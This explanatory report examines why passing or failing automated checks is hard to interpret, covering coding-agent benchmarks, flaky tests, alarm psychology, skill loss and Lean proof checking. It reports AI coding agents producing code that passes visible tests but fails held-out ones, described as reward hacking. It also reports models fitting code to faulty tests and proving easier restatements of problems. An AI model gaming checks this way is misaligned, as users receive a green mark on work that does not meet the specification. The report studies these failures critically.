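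The example assumes that tries are independent, that the chance of each outcome never changes, and that the agent submits the first version to pass. Real agents read the error messages, which can help them find the right solution or satisfy the check without solving the task. The result also depends heavily on the unsolvable tasks. If the agent could solve every task, 86% of passes would be right however often it retried.

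SPR and Prophet, two older program repair tools, generate many candidate fixes for a bug and keep one that passes the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of both tools by Long and Rinard, in which wrong fixes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools accepted an early passing fix, searching more candidates led to fewer correct repairs, because a wrong fix could pass before the search reached a right one. Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios apply only to those tools.

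### Visible and held-out tests

An agent that works until its tests pass may produce code that does what the tests check and little more. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI (2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of tests that it could run any number of times. The researchers held back a second set that the agent never saw.

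The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features as a user would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables and whether it can group rows, and a held-out test might ask for both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference solution passes all the tests, so code that meets the specification should pass both sets. The measure is the gap between them:

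gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished weak models from strong ones, but the held-out results varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code scored on average about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for solutions. Models that did better on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, though all had some gap.

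Gaps were also larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of more than 25,000, where at least one program passed every visible test but no held-out tests. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of any single program's gap.

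Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on. This fits the retry example, where later passes are worth less than earlier ones. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task but grew by 25 points in the compiler task. In several other tasks it barely changed, perhaps because the combinations were too hard for the agents even with the tests visible.

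Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. However, deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected, which were only some of the total. More often, the features worked separately but not together, which may only show that the agent couldn't build the whole system. Either way, the user sees a green mark on a program that doesn't work as specified. The held-out tests are also finite, so even a program with no gap could contain errors they miss. The tested models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may have smaller gaps, since the stronger models in the study did.

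### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Even code that passes held-out tests may not be good enough to add to a project. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether an AI or a person had written each one.

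The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' results by that figure. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. The reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the bug.

Roughly 50% of the changes that passed these tests still had errors, if an error means anything that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. The rate was lower for bugs alone, since some changes worked but were badly written. The agents also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to the reviewers as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

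The changes that maintainers reject may not need much work. In an earlier and smaller study, METR (2025) reviewed 15 pull requests from an agent and found that none could be merged as it stood, even those that had passed the human-written tests. The ones that passed were closer to finished, needing an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, compared with 42 minutes for the whole group.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to test code against maintainers' standards. Their team at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers to write 150 tasks, each with a list of requirements, including some on style and on how much of the code a change may touch. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

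One task was to write a single function that would print all of a program's warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same as if the function had printed every line, so a test of what the program prints would pass. But if someone later changes the function, for example to send warnings to a file, the change won't affect the remaining lines.

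These scores don't isolate the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge, because solutions that don't work also score zero. Cognition also sells a coding agent. A language model did some of the grading, which could introduce blind spots. Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark misclassifies 81% fewer solutions than other leading benchmarks, but that figure comes from their own analysis.

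Tests that agents write for their own code can be weaker still. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests from five coding agents. In 80.2% of them, it found weak or no signs of an explicit comparison between what the program did and what it should have done. A test without such a comparison can still reveal a crash, but it will pass a program that runs smoothly and gives the wrong answer. In the formula, s is then close to zero for wrong answers, so a pass hardly changes the probability that the answer is wrong.

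*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that nine of 30 merged changes by AI agents that were meant to make programs faster brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a speed improvement shouldn't change the program's results, and tests that confirm this are useful. But they can't show that the program is faster. The maintainers seem to have accepted the claimed speedups without a test of them.

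### Rare errors are easier to miss

As AI models and other authors improve, fewer errors reach the checker and fewer remain after a pass. But people also miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in airport luggage or a tumour on a screening X-ray, miss it more often than they would if it were common. They may stop searching sooner, and they may also want stronger evidence before they report finding something.

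The prevalence effect is separate from automation bias, because it also occurs without a checker. But a good checker makes errors rarer in the work it passes, so the two effects can be hard to tell apart. Lyell and colleagues warn that people are less able to catch the failures of very accurate automation, and this may be partly because those failures are rare.

Signal detection theory shows how the demand for stronger evidence raises the miss rate. For someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the best value of c, the threshold from the digit-grid experiment, is

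c = (1/d) × ln[(1 − p) / (kp)]

Here p is the share of the work that contains an error, d is how clearly faulty work stands out from correct work, and k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The miss rate is Φ(c − d/2), where c is the best threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. As p falls, the best threshold rises and the person misses a larger share of the errors.

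The table applies this to the checker from the start of the section, which catches 80% of errors and fails 5% of correct work. It assumes that d is 2 and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The last column gives the break-even point calculated from the three miss rates.

| Work with an error before the check | Missed without a checker (m0) | Missed after a flag (mf) | Missed after a pass (mp) | Break-even s |
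|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1% | 39% | 64% |
| 1% | 56% | 11% | 82% | 37% |

A reader who behaves this way isn't careless, because reading nearly perfect work as suspiciously as before would raise enough false alarms to outweigh the benefit of finding more errors. But mp more than doubles when the work improves. Among 10,000 pieces of work with an error rate of 10%, the checker passes 200 errors and the reader misses 78 of them. At an error rate of 1%, the checker passes 20 errors and the reader misses 16. A tenfold drop in errors therefore reduces the number that get past both the checker and the reader only about fivefold.

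The checker still becomes easier to justify when errors are rare, because people without one also miss more of them, so m0 rises along with mp. The break-even point falls from 64% to 37%. The prescribing experiment's break-even point of 41% may therefore be too high for a hospital, since every scenario in the experiment contained an error and most real prescriptions don't. Even if m0 and mf stayed at their values from the experiment and nobody ever caught an error after a pass, a checker that caught more than about 56% of errors would reduce misses.

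The calculation assumes that people know how common errors are and adjust to that rate. The film readers in the British study apparently didn't notice when cancers became much more common among unmarked X-rays, and something similar could happen to code reviewers if an agent's work suddenly got worse after an update. If the error rate rises from 1% back to 10% and the reader keeps the threshold that suited the better work, the reader misses about 165 of the 200 errors that the checker passes, compared with 78 for a reader who noticed the change.

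## Why failed checks are hard to interpret and how the skill is lost

Unlike a pass, a failed check requires somebody to find out what went wrong. The failure shows only that the work did not satisfy the check on one occasion. The cause may be an error in the work, the check or the specification, or a malfunction in the computers involved. Telling these causes apart takes knowledge that people may lose, or never acquire, when software does most of the writing and checking.

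### Four causes behind one message

In the discount example, suppose the shop takes 10% off orders of £100 or more, and the developer adds the missing test for an order of exactly £100. The test fails with the message "expected 90, got 100", which has at least four possible explanations.

| What is wrong | What happened | What a person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The work | The code gives the discount only above £100 | The rule, and what the code does with exactly £100 |
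| The check | The shop excludes gift cards from the discount, and the test's sample order is a £100 gift card | The exception, and how the test builds its order |
| The specification | The written requirement and the test say "£100 or more", but the shop now wants "more than £100", and the developer wrote that | What the shop wants today |
| The environment | The program looks up the discount on another server, got no answer and charged the full price | That the program needs this server, and whether it was working at that moment |

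The message is the same in every row. If the specification is out of date, even the code and the test are the same as when a developer makes a simple mistake, so somebody has to ask the shop which one happened.

Misdiagnosing a failed check can break correct code. A developer who doesn't know about the gift cards will probably change the code until it takes 10% off them too, and an AI agent that works until its tests pass may do the same. The check then passes because the code has the same error as the test.

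A failed check can also have more than one cause. If the server is down on a day when the code is wrong too, a developer who finds the server problem may not look for another cause. Some students in the prescribing experiment may likewise have stopped looking once they had dealt with the false alarm.

Developers judge whether their change caused a test failure by comparing the code the failing test runs with the code they changed, according to *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021). If the two don't overlap, they blame the test or its environment. For example, someone who had only reworded an email would ignore a failed discount test. This method doesn't help a developer who did change the discount, and it can mislead when a change to a settings file breaks code elsewhere.

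Mozilla's *Firefox Test Health* page divides failed test jobs into intermittent failures, problems with the infrastructure or testing software, and broken changes that developers later withdrew. It has no category for wrong requirements, understandably, since a test log doesn't contain that information.

### Benchmarks that reject correct solutions

Some of the best evidence on how often the check is at fault comes from benchmarks for coding models, where researchers have re-examined the failures. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports that METR used in its study of maintainers, counts a solution as correct if it passes tests from the project's original fix. The model sees the bug report but not the tests. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set, to remove unfair ones.

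OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed any flaw they reported. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description, which made those problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve even for a very capable model or person.

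In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A model that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. One change to a mathematics library had fixed three faults, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the models covered only one. In that case the description was at fault at least as much as the tests. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

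The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The true share may be higher because the engineers did not audit the other 362 problems. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If models couldn't solve the 82 flawed problems, most of those failures would not be evidence of the models' ability.

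Models did solve some of these tasks, which OpenAI treats as a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. A pass on an unfair test can therefore mean that the answer was in the model's training data.

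OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

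Some of the flawed tests check too little, so they let incomplete fixes pass instead of causing false alarms. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Subtracting those cases leaves 23% to 25% of the benchmark in which a correct solution might fail because the tests are too strict or the instructions are incomplete or misleading. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

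OpenAI's own models take these tests, so the company benefits from showing that some failures are unfair, although its finding that models had memorised answers reflects poorly on them. The engineers and the agents also disagreed about what was wrong. Their categories overlapped in only 74% of the cases the agents had classified, even though both could examine the tests and the engineers had a correct solution, which is more than a developer has when a check fails.

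### Why failures mean less as the work improves

The arithmetic from the previous section explains why so many of the remaining failures can be the check's fault. With the same symbols (e for the error rate, s for the share of errors caught and f for the share of correct work failed), the probability that failed work really is wrong is

es / [es + (1 − e)f]

The checker that catches 80% of errors and fails 5% of correct work would fail 425 of 1,000 reports if half of them contained an error, and 400 of those 425 (94%) would be wrong. If one in ten contained an error, it would fail 125, of which 80 (64%) would be wrong. If one in 100 did, it would fail about 58, of which only eight (14%) would be wrong.

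As authors improve, this checker's passes therefore become more trustworthy and its red marks less so, even though the checker hasn't changed. Someone who learned to take its red marks seriously when authors made more mistakes will later spend most of that effort on correct work.

### Tests that fail at random

Programmers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. The discount test that depends on another server is an example. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a real one from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. The test checks that printing an oversized graphic doesn't crash the browser. It timed out after 31 seconds on the first attempt and passed in 15 seconds on the second. It requests so much graphics memory that the process handling that memory sometimes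 crashes.

Flaky tests can cause most alarms even when only a small share of test runs are flaky. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) cites figures from Google, where about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result but 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Lampel, Just and colleagues (2021) report that Mozilla classified 53% of its failed jobs as intermittent.

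Even such a low rate matters because a change usually has to pass many tests. If 100 tests each had an independent 1.5% chance of failing at random, at least one would fail in about 78% of runs on good code (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). Real flakiness is concentrated in some tests, so the share is probably lower, but in a project with thousands of tests, most changes can still get red marks.

Gruber and Fraser surveyed 335 professional developers, of whom 51% ran into flaky tests at least once a week. The developers worried more about losing trust in the tests and wasting their own time than about the cost of rerunning tests. Their trust in a result also depended on whether it was a pass or a failure. Earlier research had described developers treating a pass as evidence that nothing had broken and a failure as a hint to rerun the test.

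Rerunning a failed test makes sense when most failures are flaky, but flaky tests can also pass by luck. If a bug makes a test fail half the time, every pass is a false pass, and the developer has an even chance of getting one on the first run. Few people rerun a test that has passed.

### Rerunning until the mark turns green

In OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, a developer can rerun all the automatic checks by commenting "recheck". Under the project's guidelines, developers aren't supposed to do this just to see whether the checks fail again. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how often they do it anyway, using 66,932 reviews from 2012 to 2022.

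Of the 41,868 reviews with at least one failed build, 55% contained a recheck after a failure. Among individual versions of a change, people rechecked 26% of those with a failed build, but only 3% of those whose builds had all succeeded. More than half of the rechecks on successful builds were on builds with failed tests that didn't count towards the result, so people may have been responding to those failures rather than to the pass.

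Of the 36,783 failed versions that people rechecked, 42% eventually passed without any change to the code, 24% after one recheck and 18% after more than one. The rechecks used about 187 years of computing time.

Maipradit and colleagues treat a success after one recheck as justified and the rest as waste. This is a fair way to count wasted resources, but it doesn't show whether the code was right. If the same code fails and then passes, something differed between the two runs. It may have been the server or the order of the tests, but it may also have been timing that exposed a bug in the code. The study did not track how many of the changes caused trouble later.

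Some systems rerun failed tests automatically. Chromium's reruns a failed test up to five times, and if any attempt succeeds, it labels the test flaky and lets the change through. If the attempts are independent, a test that fails at random one time in ten would fail all six only once in a million, so the rule removes nearly all of these false alarms. But it can also let intermittent bugs through. A bug that makes the test fail half the time would block the change only once in 64 (0.5⁶).

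Attempts often aren't independent, however. If the discount server is down for an hour, every rerun in that hour will fail and look like a bug in the code. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study in which the rerun feature in Maven, a common tool for building Java programs, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. Rerunning can pass faulty code whose bug comes and goes, and it can keep failing correct code while an outage lasts.

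### The cry-wolf effect

People who experience many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In Meyer's terms, their compliance falls.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants. People did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while working on other tasks. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. When people had no means of checking an alarm and half or fewer were true, most of them ignored a significant number of alarms.

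Earlier experiments suggest that many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so if 30% are true, they respond to about 30%. This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because in this example they would miss about 70% of the true ones. If a miss is k times as bad as an unnecessary response, responding to every alarm is best whenever the share of true ones is above 1/(1 + k), which is about 9% for k = 10.

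The effect was much smaller when people could check each alarm against other information. It depended on how much other work they had, but not on how much effort the check took. This should be encouraging for software teams, since a developer can nearly always read the log or the code. But a developer who is busy with something else is like the participants who had extra work, and rerunning a failed check is easier than investigating it.

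All 24 developers who answered a survey by Maipradit and colleagues thought it practical to read the logs of failed jobs, and 20 thought it practical to reproduce a failure on their own computer where possible. But 58% said they frequently rechecked, meaning they reran the checks. One reviewer was less inclined to look at changes with many rechecks, so reruns can reduce the attention a change gets from reviewers. The researchers had invited 936 people, and the few who answered may have been more conscientious than the rest.

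A team can also ignore failures as a matter of policy. Haben and colleagues tested what such a policy would miss, using 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds with about 1.8 million test failures. They found that 99.2% of the failures that existing prediction methods labelled flaky were in fact flaky. But a team that dismissed every failure with that label would have ignored 76.2% of the failures that revealed a real fault.

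Both figures can be true because real faults caused so few of the failures that a method can miss most of the faults and still be right 99% of the time overall. Tests that had been flaky at some point revealed more than a third of the real faults, so a test correctly labeled flaky can still fail because of a real fault. The researchers got better results by classifying each failure instead of each test, but did not consider them good enough to use. They counted a failure as a real fault if the test failed on every rerun, which could misclassify long outages as faults and intermittent bugs as flakiness.

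Users may experience more crashes when developers ignore failed tests. In *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, Rahman and Rigby (2018) compared crash reports from users across builds of Firefox. Builds that passed every test had a median of two crash reports. Builds with at least one failed test had a median of 508 among beta versions, which volunteers try out early, and 291 among versions for the general public.

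Builds with flaky failures had a median of 514 crash reports in beta versions and 234 in public ones, about as many as builds with failures in general. Among public versions, builds that failed tests with a long record of failing had the highest median, 780, though developers are presumably quickest to dismiss those failures.

These are associations, and the gap between two and 508 is too large to attribute to ignored tests alone. A build that few people install produces few crash reports whatever its quality, and a large or rushed release might both fail more tests and crash more often. Still, the figures are evidence against assuming that a failure is harmless if the test is known to be flaky.

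### Bainbridge on unused skill

Investigating a failure instead of rerunning the check takes skill as well as time, and automation can erode that kind of skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

She argues first that manual skill deteriorates when people don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching the controls, the experienced operator may do the same. If the process then behaves oddly, he can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he misjudged an adjustment. A developer has the same difficulty with a failed check when she isn't sure of either the code or the test.

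Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge also argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practice leaves people with little they can apply. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on what they had learned by running it manually. Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack those skills, though she had no data to support this prediction at the time.

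Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone called in for an emergency has to act without that preparation. Similarly, the developer who wrote the discount code last week may remember the rule about gift cards, while one who asked an agent to write it may never have known the rule existed.

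Finally, an operator takes over when something is wrong and the usual actions may not work, so taking over requires more skill than routine control. Automating the easy parts of a task can thus make the difficult parts harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

AI agents could have this effect on software teams. An agent that can run the tests will fix many simple mistakes itself, so the failures that reach a person are more likely to come from a wrong test or an unclear requirement. Those are hard to diagnose, and beginners no longer see the simple failures they would have practised on.

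### What the studies of skill measured

None of the studies discussed here measured how well people interpret a checker's failures, or whether they get worse at it. The existing evidence comes from related skills and is at best an analogy. A direct test would compare developers' diagnoses of failed builds, with known causes of all four kinds, before and after a period of working with agents.

The closest evidence is an experiment at Anthropic, which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). In it, 52 developers, most of them early in their careers, learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The developers without the assistant had run into more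 errors and had to resolve them alone, so the result is consistent with Bainbridge's account of practice and feedback.

Debugging is part of interpreting a failed check, but the quiz covered only one short session of learning. It shows that people can fail to acquire a skill when an assistant helps them, not that experienced developers lose one. Faults in the code are also only one of the four possible causes of a failed check.

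In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 experienced airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying without automation, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

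This supports Bainbridge's claims about knowledge more than her claims about manual skill. Manual skill seems to last longer than she feared, at least among these pilots. Recognising a failed instrument is like recognising a faulty test, since both mean doubting the device that reports the problem. However, the experiment compared pilots' performance on different tasks at one time and did not track whether anyone's skills declined.

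A study of colonoscopy measured doctors' performance before and after they began to use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, when they worked without the software, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterward.

The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study with a weak design. A fall in detection also doesn't necessarily mean that doctors lost skill. Doctors used to marks on the screen may search less actively when there are none, like the people who looked at less of the simulated X-rays, and might search actively again once reminded. The doctors' task was also to find growths, not to judge whether the software was right.

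For code review itself, the evidence on skill so far is opinion. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to help analyse 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, and builds a theory of how coding agents change review. Reviewers' skill is one of the theory's 26 elements. Some practitioners warn that developers are no longer building the understanding that review used to require. According to the theory, AI's effect can be positive or negative, depending on team members' expertise and how they organise review.

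Such documents record what people believe, and they over-represent enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have written some of them, and present their theory as a set of claims for others to test.

In their own GitHub data, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. This contrasts with the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, but both can be true, since more changes may get a review while each reviewer writes less. The fall also means that people are still getting practice at judging code. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with 21.5% for human-written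 ones.

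## Whether automated checking shrinks the verification problem or moves it

A checker can also break down, and somebody has to notice when it does. Bainbridge raised this problem for alarm systems in industrial plants. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so a control room needs an automatic alarm for rare faults. She then asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working properly. Operators can't watch the alarm all day either, especially after it has worked well for a long time.

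Bainbridge also pointed out that the owners of a plant install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor those decisions. He can't repeat the computer's reasoning in the time available, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A developer who receives a 25,000-line program from an AI agent, with every test passing, is in much the same position.

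### Where the regress can stop

Where people must notice a rare event quickly, Bainbridge recommended artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". A household smoke alarm has a second alarm of this kind, a chirp that sounds when the battery runs low. The chirp doesn't warn of a sensor clogged with dust, and its own circuit can fail. A third device could test that circuit, and a fourth could test the third, but this regress always ends with something that people trust without testing it further.

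One reason to stop adding checkers is cost. In the example from the section on numbers, 2.3% of passed reports still contained an error. If each of those errors would cost £10,000, a second checker that caught 80% of them would save about £184 per report and be worth buying for less than that. If its misses had a 0.5 correlation with the first checker's, it would catch only 40% of the remaining errors and save about £92. A third checker would save even less.

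A better reason to stop is that a person can easily check what remains. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 7,387 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 89 = 7,387, whether the answer came from a mathematician, an unreliable program or a lucky guess. The person multiplying might make a mistake, so the regress hasn't disappeared, but checking the product is a much smaller task than finding the factors.

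### What a proof checker verifies

Machine-checked proof is the strongest case for automated checking because it aims to leave little for people to check. In Lean, someone states a theorem in a formal language and then writes a proof, usually with tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps. Lean's kernel then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. If a tactic has a bug and produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject the proof. So nobody has to trust the tactics or the author, even if the author is an AI model. People still have to judge the statement, the axioms and the trusted base.

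A formal statement can differ from what its writer meant in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing a number by zero gives zero. A theorem that contains "n − 1" may therefore mean something unexpected when n is zero. The writer will probably notice a slip that makes the statement false, because no proof will pass, but nothing draws attention to a slip that makes the statement easier to prove than intended, because the proof passes.

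A definition can be wrong even when the formal text matches the writer's intention. Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, so the result is 4. A proof checker could not have detected that Euler's definition was too loose. He had solids without holes or cavities in mind, but mathematicians took about a century to write a definition that excluded the others.

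Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics rests on the same three, but an author can add others. Someone could declare the theorem itself an axiom and "prove" it in one line, and only a reader who ran the command that lists the axioms a theorem uses would notice.

The trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler that built it and the computer it runs on. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, computer scientists who have criticised formal verification since 1979, collect recent failures of this base. They describe what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", when people using AI tools found ways to get false axioms and unverified code past Lean's auditing commands. Lean also accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the unproved claim that any positive whole number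 eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.

Nanoda, a separately written checker, also missed the errors, which DeMillo and Lipton attribute to blind spots it shared with Lean. Independent checkers can evidently make correlated errors, as AI judges can. The essay is polemical and relies on other people's reports of the bugs, so it is a poor guide to how often the kernel fails. But it does show that a pass from Lean does not guarantee "absolute correctness", a phrase DeMillo and Lipton quote from Lean's home page.

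A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts attention because a real one would be big news, but the same bug might go unnoticed in the proof of a minor lemma. In standard logic, a contradiction is enough to prove any statement, so one false theorem in a shared library could in principle undermine everything that builds on it.

### A verified proof of an easier problem

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's AI system Aristotle on a problem by Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote a proof, and Lean accepted it. The problem, number 124 on the website *Erdős Problems*, starts with a few whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these numbers, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and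 distinct powers of 7.

The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, because 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1. By an old result, Brown's criterion, a list that starts with 1 can produce every positive whole number if no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. For any entry x after the 1s and each base d, the powers of d that come before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, the powers of all three bases before x add up to at least x − 1, which meets the criterion.

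Without the 1s, the same calculation for 3, 4 and 7 guarantees a sum of only x − 4, and the argument fails. Aristotle's proof did not settle this harder problem. Tao pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the result follows from Brown's criterion.

Lean made no mistake here. The statement Aristotle proved was close to what Erdős had written in two of his papers, so comparing the formal text with those papers would not have exposed the error in the statement. To notice it, someone had to know the third paper or wonder why a problem open for decades had such a short solution.

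AI models can also create the discrepancy. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026), a message to a system safety mailing list, describes models that rewrite a problem as an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent.

Formal statements that are accidentally easy because they misstate the intended problem are likely to be overrepresented among the ones an AI solves. Suppose a company gives its model 1,000 formal statements, 50 of which are faulty in this way. If the model proves 90% of the faulty statements and 10% of the others, it produces 45 proofs of the wrong problem and 95 of the right one, and the checker accepts all 140. Faulty statements make up 5% of the original set but nearly a third of the proofs. A researcher who announces only the successes should therefore check those statements more carefully than a random sample of the original 1,000.

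### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased AI model, along with Lean proofs of many of the results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families.

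Reports differ on how much of the release Lean had checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 results, and DeMillo and Lipton give 162 papers. The counts may refer to different units, since 300 of 722 manuscripts and 162 of 372 families are both a little over 40%. On any of these counts, more than half of the release had no Lean proof.

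OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. DeMillo and Lipton cite the withdrawals as evidence that the automated process is fragile. That is fair for the process as a whole, but the withdrawals are evidence against Lean only if the withdrawn results had Lean proofs, and none of these accounts reports that they did.

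Mathematicians mostly valued Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Infobae, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

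Their other objections concern readability and novelty, which Lean doesn't test. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Tom's Hardware mentions researchers who came across results that others had already obtained.

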